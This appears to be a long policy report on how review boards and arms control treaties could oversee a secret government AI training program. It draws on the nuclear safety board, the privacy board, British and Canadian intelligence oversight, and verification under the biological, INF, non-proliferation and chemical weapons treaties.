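| Access | Weapons plants and laboratories | Counterterrorism records, including classified ones | Records of agencies that use surveillance powers | Any national security record except cabinet secrets |
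| Expertise | Nuclear engineers | Mostly lawyers | Senior judges, with a technology panel | Mostly lawyers and former officials |
| Power to compel | Can subpoena information and require a public answer | Can ask the attorney general to subpoena people outside government | Can refuse a warrant | Can demand records |
| Protection from removal | Probably none, despite five-year terms | None, according to a 2025 appeals court order | Parliament must normally agree | Removal only for cause |
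| Public reporting | Recommendations and weekly site reports | Reports without the classified parts | Yearly report | Yearly report and redacted reviews |

### The nuclear safety board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is the nearest precedent for technical oversight of a secret weapons program. Congress created it in September 1988 because of growing concern about how well the Energy Department protected workers and the public, according to *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026). The board advises the energy secretary, whom Sosson, a department official, describes as both "operator and regulator" of the nuclear sites.

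The president appoints the five members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), who are civilian experts in nuclear safety, with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party, according to the board. The board can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Its resident inspectors work at Los Alamos and other major sites and write weekly reports, which the board publishes. By law the board does not review the safety of the weapons themselves, though it may see secret weapon information it needs to judge a plant. A board for AI research, by contrast, would have to review the model itself, because the model is the program's main product.

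The DNFSB has no regulatory authority, and the department doesn't have to follow its advice, as Exchange Monitor notes. Its main tool is the formal recommendation, a letter to the energy secretary that starts a fixed procedure:

1. The board sends a draft, and the secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The board publishes the final recommendation, unless it is classified, and the secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it publicly.
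3. If the secretary accepts, the department has 90 days to produce a plan for carrying it out.
4. If the secretary rejects any part, the board can reaffirm it. The secretary must then make a final decision and explain it to Congress.

When the board finds an imminent or severe threat, its recommendation goes to the president, who decides whether to accept it.

Energy secretaries have accepted most of the board's roughly 60 recommendations, at least in part. A public refusal is embarrassing and gives Congress a written technical argument to use against the department. But the first three steps can take 165 days. If the board objected on the first day of the test case's run, the run would end seven weeks before the department's plan was due.

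### The plutonium left in the pipeline

Recommendation 94-1, from May 1994, shows what the procedure can achieve. When weapons production stopped around 1990, workers left plutonium at whatever stage of manufacturing it had reached. Some was liquid stored in aging tanks, and some was packed in plastic that radiation was breaking down. At Hanford, about 2,100 metric tons of spent reactor fuel was corroding in two water basins near the Columbia River. The board advised the department to deal with the most urgent hazards within two or three years and the rest within eight.

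The energy secretary accepted the recommendation that August, and the department promised to finish by May 2002. It fell behind, so the board issued another recommendation in January 2000 urging it to finish the remaining work. Rocky Flats shipped out the last of its weapons plutonium in 2003. Hanford finished packaging its plutonium in February 2004 and removed the last of the fuel from the basins that October. Some work at Los Alamos took much longer.

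The board deserves only part of the credit, because Washington State and the Environmental Protection Agency were also pressing the department over Hanford. But although the board had no power to order the work, its recommendation gave several sites a common list of hazards and a schedule, and its engineers kept checking progress for a decade. The plutonium also stayed where it was, so a two-year delay was dangerous but did not defeat the recommendation's purpose, as it would for a limit on a training run.

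### The 2018 dispute over access

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which narrowed the access of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The order excluded facilities that the department thought posed little danger beyond the site boundary, reduced the board's role in protecting workers, and let officials withhold documents written before the department had made a decision. At Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, officials stopped letting board staff watch some safety deliberations.

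The department argued that it was clarifying responsibilities and avoiding duplicate oversight. This is a reasonable point, since engineers may speak less freely when an outsider is taking notes. But under the order, the organization being reviewed decided which of its buildings were dangerous enough to review. The board's members objected unanimously and held public hearings.

Congress sided with the board in the 2020 defense authorization act, which became law in December 2019. The department must now give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary, regardless of the hazard category the department has assigned to a site. The department rewrote its order in 2020 and signed an agreement with the board on working methods in 2022.

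Nineteen months passed between the order and the new law, long enough for the laboratory in the test case to complete five training runs. The board also knew what it was missing, because its inspectors already worked at the sites. A board could not complain to Congress about being shut out of a special access program it did not know existed.

### A safety board with one member

In 2017 the board's chairman, Sean Sullivan, privately proposed that the White House abolish the board as a relic of the Cold War. He resigned after journalists revealed the proposal. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, outside assessments also found that bad relationships among the members had made the agency less effective, but the agency had since fixed most of the problems.

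Vacancies have done more damage. The board needs three members for a quorum, which it lost in early 2025 when Joyce Connery retired. Acting chairman Thomas Summers's term ended on October 18, leaving Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, as the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). The board's *Press Releases* listed no new members as of April 2026.

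The 2020 defense act strengthened the board's access but also made vacancies more likely. GAO points out that the act stopped most members from serving past the end of their terms. Members can stay if that preserves a quorum, but by October 2025 there was no quorum for Summers to preserve. A president can therefore weaken the board without firing anyone, by not nominating new members.

The Spokesman-Review reported in October 2025 that the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations by January 2026 if it did not regain a quorum. Those recommendations were never binding, but the secretary had to answer them in public. Without that power, the board could offer only advice, which the secretary can ignore without explanation.

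The board's engineers are still working. Before leaving, Summers delegated limited powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports from the department (Exchange Monitor). On October 10, 2025, the board sent the department a report on the plutonium facility at Los Alamos (Shetty 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). Technical staff can evidently continue some oversight after the political process above them has failed.

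### The privacy board and bulk phone records

The 9/11 Commission recommended a board to protect civil liberties during counterterrorism work, and in 2004 Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) inside the Executive Office of the President. White House staff made more than 200 changes to its first report, and a Democratic member, Lanny Davis, resigned in protest. In 2007 Congress made the PCLOB an independent agency and removed a sentence under which members served "at the pleasure of the President." It then had no confirmed chair until May 2013.

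A month later, Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Members of Congress and President Obama asked the board to investigate. Its members and staff had clearances and could read classified files, interview officials and question the agency's account of how the program worked.

In January 2014, three of the five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the statute the government relied on did not authorize the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The board reviewed the cases that officials cited as successes and found none involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. The majority recommended ending the program. The two Republican members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed about the law and preferred to add safeguards. The surveillance court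 had repeatedly approved the program, which gave some support to their reading of the law.

Obama had announced changes to the program six days before the board published its report, after hearing its main conclusions. Congress replaced the program with a narrower one in June 2015, a month after the appeals court ruled against it. The board was therefore one influence among several, but its finding about the program's results was especially useful to critics because officials had called the program vital, and the board had read the secret files and could publicly disagree.

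The board also examined the replacement program and reported in 2020 that it had cost about $100 million over four years and had produced unique information for the FBI only twice. The NSA had already shut the program down.

But the board did not discover the bulk collection, which had run for almost 12 years before the leak. The leak also made a detailed public report possible, because the government then declassified many of the facts. Without a leak, a critical report on the test case might be so heavily redacted that readers could not tell what it was about.

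### The firings of 2025

On January 21, 2025, a White House official told Democratic members of the PCLOB to resign within two days, and Trump fired them when they refused. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* traces the case. Felten is a computer scientist, so the board lost the member best qualified to examine AI.

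In May 2025 the trial judge, Reggie Walton, a former presiding judge of the surveillance court, ruled that Congress had implicitly protected members from removal without cause, and ordered the board to take both men back. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* reported his reasoning that the board would otherwise be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee."

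On July 1 the D.C. Circuit suspended his order. *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) explains that Congress must use very clear language to restrict the president's power to remove officials, and that the board's statute contains none. Courts have sometimes inferred protection for officials who decide legal cases, but the PCLOB only analyzes and advises. In October the court put the case on hold pending a Supreme Court ruling on a similar dispute (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The appeal was apparently still undecided on November 13, 2026, when James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) urged the judges to side with the fired members.

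The board's remaining member, Beth Williams, is a Republican. The staff has kept working and in 2026 published a report on Section 702, the law that lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications through American companies. According to PCLOB's *Events and Press*, the staff concluded that Section 702 is among the country's most valuable tools against a range of serious foreign threats and that reforms since 2023 have helped privacy. A later staff report did find fault with an agency, criticizing the FBI's method of ranking domestic terrorism threats for a lack of rigor. But when the staff reached its conclusions about Section 702, the board had nobody in a position to write a dissent, as Brand and Cook had done in 2014.

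The government does have a reason to keep the board running, because an agreement that lets companies move Europeans' personal data to the United States relies partly on the PCLOB's reviews. Williams discussed that role with a European commissioner in July 2026. A treaty partner could similarly insist on a working review board before trusting an American promise to limit AI research.

### What Trump v. Slaughter means for a new board

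On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from removal without cause. The case concerned a fired member of the Federal Trade Commission. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* calls it one of the most consequential administrative law decisions in nearly a century, because it overruled a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on to create many independent agencies. The dissenters warned that the decision would also expose the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to such removals, according to DLA Piper (2026).

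A board that could order a laboratory to stop training a model would almost certainly be exercising executive power. The president could therefore fire its members for giving such an order.

A board that only investigates and gives advice has a better argument for protection from removal. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates has executive power, but his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Congress could test the argument by stating in the statute that the president may remove members only for neglect or misconduct, which would at least answer the D.C. Circuit's objection to the PCLOB statute. Drafters should still assume the protection might fail.

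Congress could place the board in the legislative branch, where the president could not fire its members. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. A legislative board could therefore inspect a training run and report on it, but could not stop it.

A safer design would make the delay automatic:

> No agency may begin a training run of more than 10^26 operations until 180 days after it gives the board its plans and access to the computing cluster. The board may shorten the wait to 30 days by a recorded vote of at least three Senate-confirmed members. No other official may shorten it.

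Under this clause, a president who fired the board or left its seats empty would have to wait the full 180 days. The statute would impose the delay, so the delay would not depend on anyone's job security. A president could still replace skeptical members with supporters, but the Senate would have to confirm them first.

### Judges in Britain and reviewers in Canada

In Britain, an intelligence agency's interception warrant normally needs approval from both a minister and a judicial commissioner before it takes effect. Lawyers call this the double lock. The commissioners are serving or retired senior judges, and they work for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who also inspects the agencies. The prime minister appoints them on the recommendation of the justice minister and senior judges. They serve three-year terms, and the government cannot remove one early unless both houses of Parliament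 agree, except in cases such as a prison sentence or bankruptcy.

Judges rarely have technical training, so the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 also requires a Technology Advisory Panel. The statistician Bernard Silverman was its first chair. Its scientists advise the commissioners on how changes in technology affect privacy and surveillance, and have published guidance on judging whether a use of AI is proportionate. This arrangement is attractive for overseeing AI research because it combines the judges' independence with the panel's expertise.

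Britain's system already covers part of AI training. An intelligence agency needs a warrant to keep and examine a large collection of personal data, such as a travel database, including to train a model. In 2024 Parliament loosened these rules for data in which people have little expectation of privacy, after the agencies complained that the old rules impeded machine learning. The commissioners' concern is still personal data, so an agency that trained a dangerous model on scientific papers and computer code would not need a surveillance warrant.

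The double lock also depends on honest applications. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner that it had stored intercepted data on a system without proper controls on copying and deletion. Some staff had known of serious risks since 2016, yet MI5 kept assuring judges that its safeguards were adequate. The judges had the power to refuse warrants but did not know they had reason to use it. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had held some of the data unlawfully for years.

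Canada's NSIRA, which began work in 2019, has stronger access powers than the PCLOB, which is limited to counterterrorism. NSIRA can review any national security or intelligence activity in any federal department, so it can follow a project from a spy agency to the military. The law entitles it to see all relevant information except cabinet secrets. Its members serve for up to five years, and the government can remove them only for cause.

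NSIRA's weakness is that its recommendations are not binding. It has also complained about slow access to files at the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's counterpart to the NSA, and has asked to search that agency's systems directly. NSIRA has begun reviewing how the security agencies use and govern AI. The review could reveal whether any of them is training advanced models, which a surveillance judge would have no reason to ask about. A separate official, the intelligence commissioner, is a retired judge who must approve certain activities. Britain mostly combines review and approval in one office.

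### Proposals for a national security AI board

Most American proposals start from the PCLOB. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body Congress created, recommended strengthening the board's ability to oversee AI in counterterrorism. That would help with a tool that picks out terrorism suspects, but it would not cover the test case, because training a general-purpose model is not a counterterrorism program.

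Patel's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* proposes a new authority modeled on the PCLOB, with the mandate and resources to build safeguards into AI systems from the start. The PCLOB has mostly reviewed programs already running, so earlier involvement would be a large change. An authority that saw a system's design could object before the laboratory spent anything on training.

In June 2026, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked a House subcommittee for wider disclosure (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, 2026). He wants Congress to pass a law limiting the executive branch's control over classified information. He warns that government secrecy combined with companies' trade secrets keeps independent auditors from examining training data and how AI systems work. A review board with clearances would partly solve this because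 its staff could see both kinds of secret. But the public would still have to rely on the board's word, and Guariglia's proposals would give outside researchers more to check.

These proposals are mainly meant to protect people from the government's use of AI, especially for surveillance. A board that reviews automated research would need different staff and much faster procedures.

### What a board for AI research would need

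The hardest staff to find would be engineers who can read training logs. Agents that start 300 experiments a day would produce about 35,000 records during a 116-day run. The staff could read only a sample and would need software, probably including AI models, to search the rest. Those models should not come from the laboratory under review, because they might share the flaws the board is looking for in the laboratory's successor model.

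Congress let the DNFSB hire engineers outside the ordinary civil service pay rules, and an AI board would need at least that much freedom. It could not match what AI companies pay, but it could offer access to unusual systems and a few years of public service, which has helped other agencies recruit. A staff of 30 or 40 might be enough for a handful of large clusters, though nobody has tried it.

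The engineers would also need to be in place before a dispute began. The DNFSB's resident inspectors are a good model. Inspectors stationed at a classified cluster could keep a continuous, read-only copy of its job schedule and experiment records, and use the technical measurements that outside inspectors would need anyway. In the test case, they could file 16 weekly reports during the run.

To use standing access, the board must know where to send its inspectors. A statute should therefore require agencies to tell the board about every cluster large enough for a frontier training run, including those in waived programs, and to admit named board members and staff to the programs that use those clusters. The executive branch would still grant the clearances, so a president who could not fire a member might revoke that member's clearance instead, and courts have been reluctant to review such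 decisions. Federal judges are less exposed to this pressure because they do not need clearances to see secret evidence in their cases.

The automatic wait would help before training but not if inspectors found something alarming after training began. For those cases, Congress could let the board's staff order a pause of up to seven days, during which the board would have to ask a judge for a longer one. The judge would have life tenure, so the president could not fire the judge over a decision. The judge should decide only a narrow question, such as whether the laboratory had exceeded its approved computing or disabled the logs.

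A training run is easier to pause than most weapons work. The software regularly saves the model's state, so engineers can stop and later resume from the last copy. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 25,000 chips idle would cost $1.2 million a day. A week's pause would cost $8.4 million, about 6 percent of the cost of the whole run. Stopping plutonium production created the hazards that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board spent a decade trying to remove.

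An agency would reply that its main concern is the delay. If a rival country were a few weeks behind, a week's pause could matter more than the money, and a 180-day wait would be longer than the training run itself. This is a serious objection. The board could meet part of it by reviewing a series of planned runs together and by using the 30-day route for laboratories with good records. But it could not avoid delay entirely, because enforcing a limit means holding up some runs.

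### Experts who come from the organizations they review

People who understand secret weapons research have usually worked on it themselves. The DNFSB's first chairman, John Conway, had been staff director of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had often promoted the nuclear program. Another early member, Herbert Kouts, had spent much of his career at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Critics of such appointments argue that former insiders share the assumptions of the people they oversee, may be reviewing friends' work, and may hope to return to the same employers.

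The nuclear board's record suggests that an insider's background does not prevent criticism. Conway and Kouts were both members when the board issued Recommendation 94-1, which described serious hazards across the weapons complex. Insiders also knew where to look for hazards, whereas an engineer who had never worked with plutonium might not have realized that its packaging was dangerous.

The phone records report gives more support to the critics. Brand and Cook, who thought the program was legal, had both been senior officials in George W. Bush's Justice Department. Their argument was respectable, and their backgrounds do not prove bias. But if all five members had come from that department, the board might well have endorsed a program that an appeals court later found unlawful.

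Most leading AI researchers work for private companies and universities, which also gives AI review boards a source of experts that nuclear weapons boards never had. Some could get clearances without ever having worked for a security agency. But company researchers have their own conflicts of interest, since their employers may sell models to the laboratory or compete with it. A board could reserve two of its five seats for people who have never worked for an agency or contractor it reviews. It could also bar members and senior staff from taking jobs with those organizations, or with companies that supply them with AI, for two years after they leave. That would make recruiting harder, but the board would need only a few dozen people.

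## How arms control treaties have dealt with secret state programs

Treaties are an attractive check on secret programs because a president who can remove every member of an American review board has no such power over another country's inspectors. But a government chooses whether to sign a treaty, and it can usually keep inspectors out of a building if it accepts the political consequences. The main weapons treaties have handled this problem very differently.

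| Treaty and year of signature | What it forbids | Whom it binds | What inspectors may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear weapons, except in five states | Non-nuclear states much more than nuclear ones | Nuclear material and related sites in non-nuclear states; what the other five choose to offer |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making or keeping biological weapons | All members equally | Nothing, because it has no inspectors |
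| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 (ended 2019) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia | Declared bases and factories, until 2001 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons | All members equally | Declared sites routinely, and any other site after a challenge |
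| New START, 2010 (expired 2026) | More than 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on each side | The United States and Russia | Declared bases, up to 18 times a year |

### The Soviet biological weapons program

Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention banned research on biological weapons and provided for inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The final text forbids members to develop weapons but lets them study dangerous germs. Compliance is hard to check, because a laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine does much of what a weapons laboratory would do. American officials doubted that the Soviet Union would accept inspections, and the US negotiator called the treaty a "gentleman's agreement," Cross (2021) reports.

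Late in 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons program. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some belonged to the military and others to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents for use as weapons. From 1984, a top priority at Biopreparat was making diseases such as plague resistant to Western antibiotics, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

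The Soviet biological weapons program grew partly because scientists wanted money. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov promoted it to a leadership that had neglected genetics. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. KGB lecturers told the researchers that the United States still had a secret program, although President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969. Senior Soviet intelligence officials probably knew this was false. The FBI and the US Army had made the lie easier to believe by feeding Moscow false reports of such a program through a double agent until 1971, though Leitenberg concludes that the reports did not affect the Soviet decision.

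In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. By the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had collected a lot of intelligence about the Soviet biological weapons program, but they did not confront Moscow at the highest level until after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for 14 years.

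### The failed inspections of the 1990s

A British and American team visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, explains in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) how the Soviet hosts had used long negotiations over procedure to clean up the sites and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the team out of the plague laboratories. At another institute, technical staff admitted to studying smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said that enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt. A deputy director of Biopreparat who had taken part on the Soviet side later defected and confirmed the deception.

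Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the Soviet biological weapons program existed, though Politburo papers show that he knew about it. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to abolish it. Leitenberg thinks Yeltsin assumed that a decree would be enough, but the officers who had run the program kept their jobs. A secret AI program could likewise continue after a leader signed a treaty if its managers wanted it to.

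In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed a joint statement allowing visits to any non-military biological site at any time. The teams chose four Russian sites. Russia defined each site by its legal owner, so if a suspicious building next door belonged to another organization, the visitors could enter it only by giving up a different site. A national laboratory could limit inspections in the same way by assigning neighboring computer halls to different contractors.

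Russia demanded visits in return, and its inspectors went to two Pfizer sites in the United States. The drug company agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the process ended in 1996, when Washington did not answer a letter from the Russian foreign minister. The visits in Russia confirmed Pasechnik's account, and Russia dismantled some equipment. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg found the three main military laboratories still closed to outsiders in 2014, and that Russian officials had gone back to denying that the Soviet program was offensive.

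Kelly believes that the American drug industry's reaction to the Pfizer visits contributed to the failure of a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. According to Dando and Whitby (2025), its ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that the approach used for many other weapons could not work for biology. In 2023, the convention's members still had not agreed on what verification would mean, according to the UN Institute for Disarmament Research's *Verifying the BWC* (2023).

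### Counting missiles under the INF Treaty

The Soviet Union destroyed some of its newest nuclear missiles in front of American inspectors while it was hiding its biological weapons program. Gorbachev and Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which required the missiles' destruction, in December 1987. By the deadline of June 1, 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet Union was bound by the INF Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention in the same years, so its general attitude toward treaties cannot explain why it carried out the first and broke the second.

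Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other lists of their missiles, launchers and bases, and inspectors visited the bases to check the numbers. The inspectors then watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles. For 13 years each side could also make short-notice visits to declared sites, with a yearly limit that started at 20. A resident American team watched the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, while a Soviet team did the same at a plant in Utah. Because Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, the Americans could X-ray some of the containers leaving the plant.

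Missiles suit this method because they are large, leave the factory on railcars, and need flight tests that satellites and radar can observe. Once a crew has crushed a missile, nobody can use it again. Research lacks these advantages. A scientist can keep a dangerous culture in a small freezer. A trillion-parameter AI model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fit on a drive the size of a phone. Inspectors could watch a laboratory erase the model and still not know whether someone had kept a copy.

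Even the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty left research unrestricted. It banned making and flight-testing the missiles it covered but let engineers design them. In 2017 the United States responded to Russian violations by starting research on a new missile of the forbidden range, and correctly said that the treaty allowed this. A limit on AI research would have to restrict the research stage itself.

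The INF Treaty gave inspectors no right to visit a suspicious site that the other side had not declared. The United States had proposed such a right in early 1987. When the Soviet Union became willing to accept intrusive inspections, American military and intelligence officials realized that Soviet inspectors could ask to enter secret American facilities, and the Reagan administration dropped the proposal in August 1987.

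Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001. According to US intelligence, Russia had secretly begun developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. The United States made the accusation public in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019, while Russia denied the violation. The timing is consistent with inspections having deterred cheating but doesn't prove that they did, because even if inspections had continued, Russia could have developed the missile at a site that inspectors had no right to visit.

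### Nuclear safeguards and the states they exempt

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons. Every other member must agree not to acquire them and must accept safeguards, the system of accounting and inspection run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors compare a state's records with the nuclear material they can measure, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it between visits.

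Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to these unequal duties in 1967, according to the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. The United States responded by offering to accept safeguards on its civilian facilities, under an agreement that took effect in December 1980. The offer excludes activities of direct national security significance. The other four nuclear states have also made voluntary offers, and the IAEA applied safeguards in all five states in 2024. However, no inspector has a right to enter their weapons laboratories. An AI treaty with the same structure would not cover the laboratory in the test case if it put the United States in the privileged group.

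Non-nuclear states can also remove some material from safeguards, because the treaty forbids them nuclear weapons but not other military uses of nuclear energy, such as submarine reactors. Under paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement, a state must tell the IAEA about the planned use and promise not to make weapons from the material. The state and the IAEA then agree how long safeguards will stop and what the state will report. This arrangement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity" (quoted in Rockwood 2017, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*). The ban on weapons still covers the submarine fuel, but the IAEA may be unable to check that nobody has diverted it (Carlson 2021).

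Canada explored such an arrangement in the late 1980s but gave up its submarine plans, and no state had completed an arrangement by 2017. Australia was still negotiating its own in June 2026, according to *Agenda item 11* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026). Brazil and South Korea also want nuclear submarines. Rauf (2026) warns that the three programs will exploit critical weaknesses in the safeguards system.

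Brazil and Argentina declared submarine propulsion a peaceful use of nuclear energy, and their joint agreement with the IAEA provides for "special procedures" instead of a withdrawal from safeguards. An AI treaty that banned only certain military projects would invite similar arguments about which projects it covered. The sponsor of the test-case laboratory could claim that the successor model was a research tool and therefore outside the ban.

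### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear center at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. Iraqi scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons in buildings at the same complex that the inspectors did not visit. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to build a bomb quickly, using highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under safeguards.

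After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq much greater powers by making intrusive inspections a condition of the ceasefire. Few governments would accept such inspections without having lost a war. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment away from a base near Fallujah, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots over their heads. That September, Iraqi forces held another team in a Baghdad parking lot for four days because it had found documents about the nuclear weapons program.

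The IAEA began using its existing power to request a special inspection of an undeclared site. In February 1993 it asked to see two places in North Korea where it suspected the government was hiding nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision, then withdrew in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The request exposed a problem that accounting for declared material had missed, but the IAEA could not force North Korea to open the sites.

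In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol to address the gaps found in Iraq. States that adopt it must declare much more of their nuclear industry. Inspectors can request access with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of nuclear material.

Of these treaties, the Additional Protocol comes closest to tracking research. States must describe work on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material, when the government funds, authorizes or controls the work or someone does it on the government's behalf. This wording covers contractors, while many of the AI bills in Congress leave unclear whether they do. A similar clause in an AI treaty could require a government to declare automated research before any large training run began, but inspectors would need another source to learn about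 a project the government left out.

The IAEA reported that 144 states had Additional Protocols in force by June 30, 2025. It assessed 31 states for 2024 that had a full safeguards agreement but no protocol, and for those it could conclude only that the declared material had stayed in peaceful use. The United States has had its own protocol in force since 2009, but it may exclude activities of direct national security significance. That exclusion would cover most of the test-case laboratory's work.

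### Challenge inspections and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, provides for "challenge inspections" designed for secret sites. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, whether or not that country has declared the site. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the team. Its executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection and can do so only by a three-quarters vote that excludes the two countries in the dispute, according to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002).

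The timetable is fast enough for inspecting a training run. The treaty gives the country 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, and up to 108 hours to let them into the site. They may then stay for 84 hours, so the whole process can take eight and a half days, or about 7 percent of the 116-day training run in the test case. But the wait of up to 108 hours is a bigger problem for inspecting computers than chemical plants. Inspectors may still find traces of nerve agent after a hurried cleanup, while a laboratory could move a model and alter its logs in an afternoon.

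Managed access is meant to let inspectors determine whether there has been a violation without learning unrelated secrets. The host may cover equipment, put away documents, let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all, or limit a chemical test to showing whether banned substances are present. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

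British officials tried these methods in practice inspections at their own secret military and government sites. Tucker reports that they concluded they could provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive. They also learned that inspectors became suspicious when the hosts were too helpful. But the British government wanted its exercises to succeed. Kelly found that managed access failed in Russia because it needed a high level of cooperation, and hosts who abused it only created more suspicion.

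Hosts may log off computer systems and turn off displays during an inspection. This protects a chemical plant's secrets while leaving its pipes and tanks visible, but in an AI laboratory it would hide nearly everything that matters to inspectors. A treaty on AI research would need narrower rules that kept some measurements visible, perhaps through devices that report only a yes-or-no result, as scientists have proposed for warheads.

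### Why nobody has made a challenge

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection. Tucker's reasons for this include political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear that the accused country will demand an inspection in return. An inspection that finds nothing may also make a guilty government look innocent. Governments have milder options. According to UNIDIR (2023), the OPCW has dealt with many shortfalls through informal clarification and technical help, which may work better than a public accusation when a country has simply failed to carry out its duties.

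Serious accusations have not led to challenges either. In July 2026, the United States repeated its accusation that Sudan had used chemical weapons in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*. The United States had already responded with sanctions.

Syria's government joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up some 1,300 metric tons of chemicals, but it kept other weapons and continued to use them. After a 2018 attack killed about 43 people in Douma, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considered whether other members should finally request such an inspection. They did not, though in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW. Rebels overthrew the government in December 2024. *Syria destroys 42 bombs in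 chemical stockpile purge* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reports that the new authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs by September 2026, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), a report from Syria's state news agency, describes the weapons as previously undeclared. Inspectors had questioned the old government for years about gaps in its declaration, but they got cooperation from the government that replaced it.

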